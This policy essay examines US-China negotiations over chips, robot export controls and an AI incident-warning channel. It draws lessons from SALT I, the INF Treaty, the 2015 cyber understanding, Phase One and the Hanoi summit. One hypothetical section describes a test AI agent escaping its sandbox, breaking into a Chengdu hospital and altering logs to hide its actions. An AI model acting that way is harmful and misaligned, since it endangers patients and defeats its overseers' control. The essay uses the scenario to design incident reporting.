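Xi can change policy without worrying about midterm elections or a court striking down his tariffs. After the Busan meeting, his government suspended a large set of rare-earth controls that it had announced three weeks earlier. He could also have Chinese officials meet American engineers every month if he chose to.

Xi has committed to making China independent of American chips. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he told the leadership to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to hold to 自立自强, roughly "self-reliance and self-strengthening". Officials in ministries and provinces have since built careers on that instruction, and companies have built factories to carry it out. A Chinese negotiator who agreed to buy a large number of American chips would be asking them all to delay that work, and Huawei would be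 among the losers.

This helps to explain why Trump's chip offers have brought him so little. China still appears to need American computing power, since its foreign and commerce ministries would probably not have objected to the November rules if Chinese companies had no use for rented Nvidia chips. Beijing seems to want its companies to have access for now without becoming dependent, and renting abroad suited that aim. A sensible American offer would therefore be about rented computing, but Washington has just tightened the rules on it.

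In any agreement about accidents, secrecy would limit Xi more than industrial policy would. China revised its law on state secrets in 2024 to cover 工作秘密 ("work secrets"), matters that are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. An embarrassing failure at a Chinese laboratory easily fits that description. Rules from 2021 on software flaws, 网络产品安全漏洞管理规定, give companies two days to report a flaw in their own products to the industry ministry. They also forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

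Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese engineers will have concluded that they should tell the state first and foreigners later, if at all. Many AI incidents will involve such flaws, because agents can use them to break into networks.

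Xi could order an exception for a warning line, and American intelligence agencies are also reluctant to share information. His harder problem is that he would have to rely on China's security services to tell him what there was to disclose. They could follow the letter of his order while classifying anything awkward as too minor to report.

Chinese ministries also have different jobs, and their decisions sometimes conflict. The Commerce Ministry negotiates with Bessent and runs export controls. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content and algorithms, told companies not to buy an Nvidia chip during the trade talks. The Foreign Ministry promotes global AI governance, and the industry ministry wants Chinese companies to grow. An agreement on AI incidents would need at least these four and the security services, and none of them can give orders to the others. The Chinese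 commentary account 玉渊谭天 blamed the thin September text on a lack of time, but the number of offices that had to agree may also have contributed.

American officials have sometimes claimed that Beijing is more deeply divided. When China announced its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Bessent said that Xi might not have known about them, and a senior US official described a fight between Chinese agencies that was affecting the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Scott Bessent slams China* (2025). There is reason to doubt these claims, because it helped Washington to suggest that Xi could back down without contradicting himself. The same official also said that Li Chenggang, He Lifeng's chief trade negotiator, had threatened retaliation "beyond all expectations" in August, which suggests that the controls were planned.

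Officials on both sides have also repeatedly undermined truces, leaving the leaders or their chief negotiators to repair them. Days after the Geneva deal of May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American rules. Beijing said this seriously undermined what the negotiators had agreed, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. That September, Commerce issued its affiliates rule, which covered companies at least 50% owned by those on US export-control lists (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that China's October measures were partly a response and included a similar 50% rule.

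Finally, many people in Beijing suspect that Americans talk about safety in order to slow China down. The suspicion has some basis, since some Americans who favour slowing AI development want tighter export controls first. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 (全球人工智能治理倡议) supports testing and risk assessment, but opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development. Chinese diplomats still work from this position. It leaves room for incident warnings and shared tests, but a common limit on training would be much harder to reconcile with it, particularly while Washington was cutting off the chips needed for training. Several Chinese experts also reject a general slowdown on its merits.

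Trump faces the reverse problem, because some members of Congress see every technical exchange as a Chinese intelligence operation. They can now cite the Megaspeed story, whatever the investigators find.

### China's answer: controls on robots

Beijing did not retaliate in Shenzhen. On 30 November, 11 days after the summit and two weeks before the next one, China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced export controls on advanced robots that walk on legs or wheeled legs, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Exporters will need a licence for robots that meet certain thresholds, such as a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour for legged robots, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The controls also cover strong robotic joints, four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology, including mechanical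 hands and the coordination of robot swarms.

China's official reason for curbing exports of humanoid robots is that they can do military work, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. That is true, and the American government says much the same about chips. But The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called the move tit-for-tat after Washington restricted some foreign-made robots in July and remote access to chips in November. China has leverage here because its companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. It had also recently banned exports of tunnel-boring machines, according to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026).

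China's export controls on certain robots will hurt Chinese companies first. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reported that Unitree, a leading robot maker, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad and that its shares fell about 8% after the announcement. Beijing was willing to accept that harm, but it chose a fairly mild measure. American factories barely use humanoid robots yet, whereas a loss of rare earths would affect them within weeks, and renewed rare-earth controls would probably have ended the truce.

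The timing of the controls also helps Xi. They start on 29 December, after Miami and before the truce expires on 10 January, so he can offer to relax them in exchange for US concessions on chips. China's officials have in effect given him a new concession to make, as American officials did for Trump, perhaps unintentionally, with the affiliates rule in 2025.

### Who overrides whom?

Trump and Xi can override their governments when the concession is to permit something or call something off. Trump rescued ZTE, licensed the H200 and let his officials suspend the affiliates rule. Xi's government shelved its rare-earth controls. In each case, one department could use or drop its power with a signature. To stop the concession, opponents in the US had to assemble a majority in Congress, and those in China had to persuade Xi.

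Congress has become better at limiting the president's concessions to China. It failed to restore the ZTE ban in 2018 and to pass the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but in December 2026 even the Republican leaders agreed to put three chip bills in the defence package. The approvals of hundreds of thousands of H200s and the Nvidia scandal probably helped to persuade them. If the bills pass, they will stop Trump from making larger concessions.

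An AI safety agreement would test the two leaders differently, because it would require people below them to do things they would rather avoid. A company employee would have to admit to an accident, an official would have to pass on the report, and an intelligence agency would have to let it leave the country. Trump got Huang his job back in 11 days, and Xi can send a delegation anywhere he likes, but neither has yet shown that he can make his security services tell a rival about a mistake.

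## What do earlier agreements show about leaders and officials?

Rival governments have sometimes made their security services reveal things they would rather hide. In 1988 the Soviet army let American inspectors into its missile bases, after decades of refusing. Leaders and officials both contributed to that change and to four other negotiations relevant to the AI talks. Americans negotiated with Moscow in two of the five cases, with Beijing in two and with Pyongyang in one.

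| Case | Who broke the deadlock | Who wrote the terms | How the governments checked compliance | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972), on nuclear missiles and missile defences | Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, in secret | Mostly the official delegations; Kissinger settled the last points in Moscow | Satellites, and a joint commission for complaints | The treaty on missile defences, 30 years; the freeze on offensive missiles, five years on paper |
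| INF Treaty (1987), on medium-range missiles | Reagan and Gorbachev in part at Reykjavik; Gorbachev alone four months later | Delegations in Geneva, with help from the foreign ministers | Inspectors on the ground | 31 years |
| Obama-Xi understanding (2015), on commercial hacking | Senior officials, under threat of American sanctions | The same officials | No agreed method; American agencies and security companies watched | About three years at most, according to Washington |
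| Phase One trade deal (2020) | Trump and Xi, who twice got the talks going | Trade negotiators | Trade statistics | China missed the purchase targets from the first year |
| Hanoi summit (2019), on North Korea's nuclear weapons | Nobody | No agreed text | Nothing to check | No result |

### SALT I: an official negotiation and a secret one

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and soon stalled. Moscow was quickly building large land-based missiles, so Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences together. Moscow wanted to limit only the defences. Gerard Smith, who ran the small US arms control agency, led the American delegation.

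Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, bypassed Smith. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how he took a proposal to the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. Washington would accept an ABM agreement if Moscow stopped starting new land-based missiles while the two governments worked on offensive limits. The Politburo approved the idea in principle within about a month, but Kissinger and Dobrynin needed until May to settle the wording. Nixon announced the breakthrough on 20 May. The secretaries of state and defence had not known about the channel, and Smith learned of it the day before the announcement.

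The breakthrough may not have needed a secret channel. Raymond Garthoff, who served on Smith's delegation, accepted in an interview for the National Security Archive that Kissinger and Dobrynin had found a new basis for the talks. But he had no doubt that the delegations could have reached a similar outcome if the White House had let them explore the same ideas. He was defending his own team, but his argument is plausible, because Nixon had to let someone explore a compromise and could have chosen Smith.

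William Van Cleave, another adviser to the delegation, gave a reason to doubt that Smith could have used this freedom. "We negotiated with ourselves," he told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972, according to the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973). He said American agencies had bargained so hard with each other that their proposals were already compromises when the Soviets first saw them, which left little to trade. He contrasted those complex proposals with the simple terms Nixon finally signed.

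Running two negotiations at once caused confusion. In early May 1971 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, began describing to Smith roughly what Kissinger had offered Dobrynin. Smith took this for a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it. In a telephone call reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that he couldn't tell Smith the truth. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and that the Soviet delegates knew nothing of the secret talks. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that Soviet negotiators did know about the talks and periodically tried to exploit them.

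Kissinger also left gaps in the text. He wanted Moscow to state in its letter that the governments would conclude the offensive and defensive agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin warned that reopening the wording would cause more delay, so Kissinger settled for recording the American interpretation in a separate note. Within days the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the offensive freeze only after finishing the ABM agreement. Smith had already written on 19 May about "how loose the drafting was" and recorded telling Kissinger that he could take no responsibility for it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*.

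Submarines were the least settled point, because the 1971 announcement promised only "certain measures" on offensive weapons. In March 1972 Kissinger admitted to Nixon that he didn't really want submarine missiles in the agreement, but said they could not go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The question was still unresolved when Nixon reached Moscow in May. Kissinger had kept the American delegation in Helsinki, and on the night before the signing he had to telephone Smith for advice.

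Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he did not know enough about the Moscow exchanges to give firm advice. He suggested a compromise on the remaining difference, 60 old launchers on 20 diesel submarines, but warned that its conditions were easier to state than to turn into treaty language. He then had second thoughts and worried about giving the Soviets a "free ride". Kissinger answered that these missiles had a range of 300 to 700 miles and made up less than 3% of the Soviet force, and that the compromise would rid the Soviets of 240 other launchers. Kissinger probably had the better argument about the missiles, but he was making it to Smith by telegram, hours before the ceremony, when Smith should have been there in person.

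Other gaps were not Kissinger's fault. The agreement barred the Soviets from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, without defining "heavy". They later deployed the SS-19, which was far bigger than the light missile it replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that Moscow left such terms vague because doing so served its interests. That fits the record on heavy missiles, since Smith's delegation pressed for a definition and the Soviets refused.

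The delegations also did work for which they got little credit. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, describes one example, a 1970 formula that defined strategic weapons as those with which the two countries could hit each other's homelands, and so kept American bombers in Europe out of the count. Nitze spent much of 1971 on common definitions for the ABM Treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The freeze on offensive missiles, which Kissinger completed in the final hours, was to last only five years, but the two governments had always meant it to be temporary, so the difference doesn't prove that officials draft more durable agreements.

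The freeze left the Soviets with more missiles than the Americans, and Kissinger's methods made critics suspicious of what else he had conceded. Congress approved the freeze with an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson that demanded equal levels in any future treaty. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. In the Los Angeles Times article *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a nuclear specialist on Ford's staff recalled waiting in Washington to hear how the issues he had prepared were resolved. A few days later he heard that "The Russians are writing it up." Negotiators took until 1979 to turn the agreement into a treaty, partly because they disagreed about which weapons the leaders had meant to cover.

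SALT I is weaker evidence for the value of face-to-face summits than people often assume. Nixon did not meet Brezhnev as president until a year after the breakthrough in the talks, and Kissinger recalled in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Nixon had no interest in the technical details. Two trusted envoys did the bargaining, much as Bessent and He Lifeng do now on AI. Unlike the SALT envoys, Bessent and He meet openly, so American officials know about the negotiation and can ask about it.

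### Reykjavik: a failed summit and a treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland in October 1986 at about three weeks' notice. American officials expected a modest meeting to prepare for a full summit in Washington. Gorbachev arrived with proposals covering most of both countries' nuclear arsenals, and by the second afternoon he and Reagan were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defences to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused.

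Officials made progress during the night between the two days. Nitze, by then 79, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, worked until morning on long-range weapons and agreed on ceilings that later went into the START treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev themselves came close to a deal to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev would not sign anything without limits on missile defence.

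On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. No delegate could have made that decision for him, but he made it in Moscow and did not need Reagan in the room. At Reykjavik he had learned that a deal on the missiles was possible and that Reagan would not trade away the defence programme to get it. He might have learned both from his diplomats, though perhaps less convincingly.

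The two governments could move quickly after that because their delegations had been negotiating in Geneva, with one long break, since 1981. They had to settle where each missile was, how to destroy it, who could watch and how much notice inspectors must give. Washington had long demanded inspections almost anywhere. When Moscow began to agree, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet inspectors would be visiting them too, and in August 1987 Washington scaled back its demands. Agencies that now want to read Chinese reports of AI accidents may have similar reservations once they see what they would have to share in return.

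Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, 14 months after Reykjavik. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice for 13 years, until 2001, and each country stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. The alleged violation came after inspections had ended, but Russia's relations with the West had also become much worse by then.

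Officials had already found a way out of the deadlock in July 1982, when Nitze and the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sat on a log in the mountains near Geneva and worked out a compromise on the same missiles. Both governments rejected it. By 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce its military burden, and he accepted roughly the ban that Reagan had proposed in 1981. Gorbachev's arrival in power probably mattered more than the Reykjavik summit.

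### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US-China agreement on AI incidents is the short understanding of 25 September 2015 about Chinese hackers stealing business secrets from American companies. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security.

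American pressure had been building for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial espionage. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and at the end of August American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit within a month and did not want sanctions to spoil it. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, with a large delegation, and Meng spent several days in September working out the terms with American officials. The presidents then announced the agreement. Xi's role was to give a powerful subordinate the authority to settle, and the date of the visit set a deadline for both teams.

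Intrusions fell sharply. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye, an American security company, identified 262 successful break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, near the peak. Researchers had tracked 60 to 70 active groups in 2013, but only 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches had fallen by 90% over two years and that China appeared to be keeping its word.

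The dates do not fit that conclusion very well. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Segal (2016) warned in *Cyber Week in Review* that the figures did not prove the deal was working.

FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for their own purposes. Public reports had exposed Chinese units by name. MIT Technology Review describes the argument that the 2014 indictments deserve credit, since they came just as the decline began. Some hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye noted that one group, after a report exposed its tools, replaced them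 with ones that were harder to detect. The company could see only some networks, mostly those of its own customers, so it could have missed such changes.

The agreement may still have helped to keep intrusions low after 2015, when the threat of sanctions had eased, though nobody can tell how many there would have been without it. Its wording also made violations hard to prove, because they depended on the purpose of the theft. For example, FireEye saw intruders collect data on navigation software, which could be useful to a navy or a company, but an outside observer cannot tell from the theft alone who will use the data.

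Trump's administration reaffirmed the understanding in October 2017, so it survived a change of president. A year later an official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the understanding allowed. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and called this a breach of the 2015 promise. Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which weakened Beijing's incentive to comply and gave Washington another reason to publicise violations.

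### Phase One: targets that anyone could check

Trump and Xi got the trade talks moving twice. They agreed on a truce over dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018 while their officials negotiated, and they restarted the talks in Osaka the next June after a breakdown. US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and Vice-Premier Liu He negotiated the terms. Xi did not sign the deal himself; Trump welcomed Liu to the White House for the ceremony on 15 January 2020, as The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022) recounts.

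The text was long and detailed, with chapters on intellectual property, farm goods and financial services, but Trump cared most about sales. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate, for a total of $502.4 billion. Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, used trade statistics to track the purchases. The Jakarta Post (2022) reports his final count as $288.8 billion, or 57% of the commitment.

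The total is also $13.6 billion less than two years of exports at the 2017 level. Bown therefore concluded that China had bought none of the additional $200 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022).

Bown's institute blamed the pandemic for only part of the first year's shortfall, Elegant (2021) reported in *The centerpiece of Trump's trade deal with China 'failed spectacularly'*. The pandemic disrupted trade within weeks of the signing, and Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX. But the targets also required purchases averaging about two-thirds above the 2017 level, while both countries kept most of their new tariffs. Negotiators had produced precise numbers that suited Trump politically, but they had little reason to think Chinese buyers would want the goods.

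Phase One had better public evidence of compliance than any other agreement here, but that evidence did little good. The deal Liu signed let the complaining government suspend its own obligations or impose measures, but doing so would have restarted the trade war. Neither Trump nor Joe Biden took those steps when China's purchases fell short. Bown told Fortune (2020) that even an imperfect deal had benefits for both countries, and the trade war did stop escalating after the signing. Phase One did fairly well as a truce, but it failed to secure the purchases, its only commitment set in dollars.

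### Hanoi: a summit before the work was done

In March 2018 Trump accepted an invitation to meet the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un almost as soon as South Korean envoys delivered it. They met in Singapore that June and signed a short statement in which Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". American officials took this to mean that North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons, but North Korea had long used the phrase to include removing the American nuclear threat.

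In August 2018, Trump appointed Stephen Biegun to work out the details. North Korean officials avoided detailed talks with him for months, and he did not meet his new counterpart, Kim Hyok Chol, until January 2019, weeks before the second summit. Biegun's team found that the North Koreans would discuss diplomatic offices and a declaration ending the Korean War but left discussion of nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un. Kim Jong Un had good reason to prefer dealing with Trump, who seemed more generous than his officials and had already suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

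In Hanoi on 28 February, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the main United Nations sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted the whole nuclear programme dismantled, including sites outside Yongbyon, and left before lunch. The two governments then publicly disagreed about how much relief Kim had asked for. American officials later said that in the last minutes they were still trying to establish which facilities Kim meant by "Yongbyon", a question that officials normally settle months before a summit.

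More preparation might not have produced an agreement. Kim may never have intended to give up his weapons, and better-briefed officials would then only have discovered the deadlock before Trump travelled to the summit. But Kim might have settled for less if he had expected less from Trump. The leaders' relationship did not repair the damage either. They met again at the Korean border in June and ordered new working talks, which broke down in October after one day.

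### What five cases can prove

Kissinger and Dobrynin broke a deadlock without a meeting between Nixon and Brezhnev, so leaders don't always have to meet first. The Reykjavik summit was useful even though it ended without an agreed text. A few cases like these can disprove a general rule, but it is much harder to estimate how much a summit improves the chances of a deal, because leaders choose when to meet and may do so when a deal is already likely.

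Advisers don't want a president to attend a summit that fails, so they often wait to arrange one until a deal is close. Summits and agreements therefore tend to occur together even if the summits contribute nothing. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 40 are close to a deal and 60 are far from one. Whether or not the leaders meet, 80% of the close talks and 10% of the distant ones succeed. If leaders attend 30 of the close talks and 10 of the distant ones, 25 of the 40 talks with a summit succeed, compared with 13 of the 60 without one.

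| | Leaders met | Leaders did not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a deal | 24 of 30 succeeded | 8 of 10 succeeded |
| Far from a deal | 1 of 10 succeeded | 5 of 50 succeeded |
| All negotiations | 25 of 40 succeeded (63%) | 13 of 60 succeeded (22%) |

In this example, summits make no difference to the chance of success, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that they nearly triple it. A researcher could correct the mistake by comparing only talks that were equally close to a deal, but would have to judge how close they were without looking at how they ended.

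A simple count of successes can also understate what leaders contribute, because officials settle the disputes they can and pass the hardest ones up. A president who resolves 30% of those may be doing better than officials who resolve 80% of the easy ones. Reykjavik would look like a failure in any such count, although it came before the most successful of the four agreements.

It is also hard to separate the effect of meetings from the effect of pressure. The threat of sanctions in 2015 gave Xi a reason both to send Meng to Washington and to restrain his hackers, so an observer could easily credit the meeting with what the threat had achieved. American tariffs had a similar effect in the talks that led to Phase One. The AI break-ins of 2026 may likewise have prompted both the leaders' interest in AI and the incident channel.

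Failures also leave fewer traces. In May 1971, Nixon hid the SALT channel from senators whose votes he badly needed, and Garrity and Mahan suggest he did so partly because he feared what a last-minute collapse would do to his position if it became known. If the Soviets had backed out, outsiders might have learned nothing until historians heard his tapes. Some back channels run by presidents who made no tapes have probably been forgotten because they came to nothing. Officials' quiet successes get overlooked as well. The American and Soviet navies largely negotiated their own agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and far fewer people have heard of it than of the Reykjavik summit.

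Comparing Reykjavik with Hanoi gets around part of this problem, because both were hastily prepared summits that ended without an agreement. The Americans and Soviets had negotiators who knew the subject and had years of drafts to work from, so they could use Gorbachev's concession within days. Biegun had no comparable work to draw on, and his North Korean counterparts were not authorized to begin it. On AI, American and Chinese officials are closer to Biegun's position, since their governments have not published a definition of an incident or confirmed a second round of talks. But Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race, while Kim probably thought his weapons guaranteed his rule. The leaders' different aims could explain what followed each summit, regardless of the officials' work.

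### What larger samples show

Researchers have tried to do better by studying hundreds of leaders' visits. James Lebovic and Elizabeth Saunders examined where American presidents and secretaries of state traveled from 1946 to 2010. They found that countries' strategic importance largely determined the destinations, whoever was in office. This supports the warning about selection, because strategically important countries would have more dealings with Washington even if the president stayed home.

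The effects of leaders' visits are easier to measure in trade than in trust. In 2007 the economist Volker Nitsch found that a typical visit by a French, German or American leader between 1948 and 2003 was associated with exports about 8 to 10% higher. Leaders may travel where business is already growing, and companies may delay signing contracts until a visit, so the visits did not necessarily cause the whole increase.

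Summits also benefit the politicians themselves, so leaders have good reasons to hold them even when they produce very little. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush compared people interviewed just before and just after a foreign leader's visit, and found that the visits improved the host public's opinion of the visiting leader. Because the interviews were so close together, long-term trends are less likely to explain the difference. Matt Malis and Alastair Smith found that foreign leaders who met the American president were less likely to lose office, and argued that the meeting shows a leader's domestic opponents that Washington supports the leader.

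None of these studies measured whether governments kept the promises their leaders made. To find out, researchers would need a list of negotiations that included the failed ones, a record of how far officials had got before the leaders stepped in, and some way to observe compliance for years afterwards. Bown could observe compliance for soybeans and aircraft because customs officers count them. FireEye's specialists studied 262 break-ins but couldn't tell whether Xi's promise had prevented any others.

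## What would the AI incident channel need in order to work?

Trump and Xi announced the AI incident channel in September, but officials have to build it. They must decide who answers, what counts as an incident and what a warning must contain, so the channel is a fair test of whether officials can carry out a leaders' decision. The idea dates to at least June 2024, when *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* appeared.

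The public knows little about the channel beyond its purpose. Bessent said in November that it would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. The staffing, the threshold for an alert and the response to one were still not public a week later. Neither government has published a duty to reply or a rule on keeping alerts secret. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash.

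On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what they would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails could include rules for the channel, but for now they are another term that officials still have to define. Some rules may already exist in private. Keeping telephone numbers and codes secret would be reasonable, but AI companies cannot report incidents above a threshold unless they know what it is.

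### An AI agent in a hospital

In a hypothetical example, a company in San Francisco is training an AI agent to find weak points in a mock hospital network. Someone gets a setting wrong, and the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a real hospital in Chengdu. At 2 p.m. on a Saturday in Chengdu, 1 a.m. in Washington, nurses at the hospital cannot open patients' medication records.

The hospital's technicians are the first to notice the intruder, which works very fast, comes through rented servers in Singapore and alters logs to hide what it has done. The hospital has up to four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which then has one hour to tell Beijing if the incident is serious enough. By 7 p.m. officials in Beijing know that something foreign has disabled a hospital, but they don't know who sent it or why.

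An engineer in San Francisco sees strange traffic and stops the agent at 4 p.m. Chengdu time. She knows that it left the test but not where it went. Officials in Washington are asleep, and her company may have no legal duty to tell anyone.

The first message would therefore probably be a question from Beijing. Bessent has described a line for warnings, but a government can only warn about accidents it knows of, and the victim will often know first. So the two governments also need a way to ask each other about suspected accidents and an obligation to answer.

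Someone in Beijing must then decide to use the channel. If that takes a minister's approval, the security services may argue for watching the intruder in silence, and hours will pass. It would be better to let a duty officer send a short first message that accuses no one and gives the time, the affected network addresses, what the software did and whether it is still active. The American duty officer would send the addresses to government engineers, who would telephone the main AI companies and ask whether any of their agents had contacted those addresses. With luck, the engineer in San Francisco would recognise them.

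By 10 p.m. in Chengdu, Washington could reply that an American company had lost control of an agent during a test and had stopped the agent at 4 p.m. The reply would list every account the agent had created, every file it had changed and every backdoor it had left in the network.

Chinese technicians could check much of this against their own records. Those records should show the intruder's activity ending at 4 p.m., and the list should include things the technicians had not yet found. An intelligence service that had been caught could also stop and claim an accident, but handing over the full list would end its access. The list is therefore good evidence of an accident, though not proof, because a spy agency might give up its access to one hospital to protect a more valuable target.

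The value of the reply also depends on how often real accidents produce one. Suppose Beijing initially considers an attack and an accident equally likely, and believes an American attacker would send a convincing false reply 5% of the time. If 60% of real accidents produce a convincing reply, then receiving one lowers the probability of an attack to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. Receiving none raises it to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

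| Accidents followed by a convincing message | Chance of an attack if a message arrives | Chance of an attack if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 54% |
| 60% | 8% | 70% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% |

A more reliable channel makes messages more reassuring but also makes silence more alarming. In the bottom row, one accident in ten still produces no message. Beijing would then be 90% sure that it was under attack, even though the Americans might just not have found the right company yet.

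A holding reply would reduce this danger. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must at least acknowledge a query from the World Health Organization about a possible outbreak within 24 hours. An AI channel would need a faster reply, perhaps within an hour, but "we are checking and will write again at midnight" would be enough. Washington and Beijing agreed to something similar in their 2015 understanding on hacking, which called for timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and a hotline for resolving problems with those requests.

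### What companies must report at home

The United States has no federal law on reporting AI accidents, and the closest rules are state laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has no separate reporting rule for AI accidents, but its rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover some of the same events.

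| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers, to the state emergency office | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model files; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Large developers, to an office in the state's financial regulator | Serious safety incidents, along similar lines | 72 hours |
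| US health privacy rules | Hospitals, to the federal health department | Breaches of at least 500 people's health data | 60 days |
| China, critical infrastructure | Operators, to their regulator and the police | Incidents rated "relatively major" or worse | One hour |
| China, other networks | Operators, to the provincial cyberspace office | The same | Four hours |

In China, an incident counts as "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

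The Chinese deadlines are far shorter, but they mainly help when China is the victim, because the duty to report falls on whoever runs the damaged network. If a company in Hangzhou lost control of an AI agent that then broke into a hospital in Ohio, the company could argue that it had nothing to report because its own network was undamaged. The hospital would have 60 days to report stolen patient data, though it would probably call the FBI much sooner.

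California has the opposite gap. Its law covers the company that built the agent, but loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The agent in Chengdu could stop a hospital's work for a day without meeting that test. If a patient were harmed, the report would go to the state government, which may but need not pass it to the federal government. A 15-day reporting deadline is also of little use to an American duty officer who has to answer Beijing within the hour.

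The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, thought his state could go first in building trust and a framework for cooperation while the federal government moved slowly. California would at least have incident reports to work from. But American states cannot conduct their own foreign policy, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to resolve a suspected attack through a state government.

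The two countries' AI industries also differ in openness. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may still tell their government a good deal in private. The channel mainly needs formal notices to a government body, which NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge.

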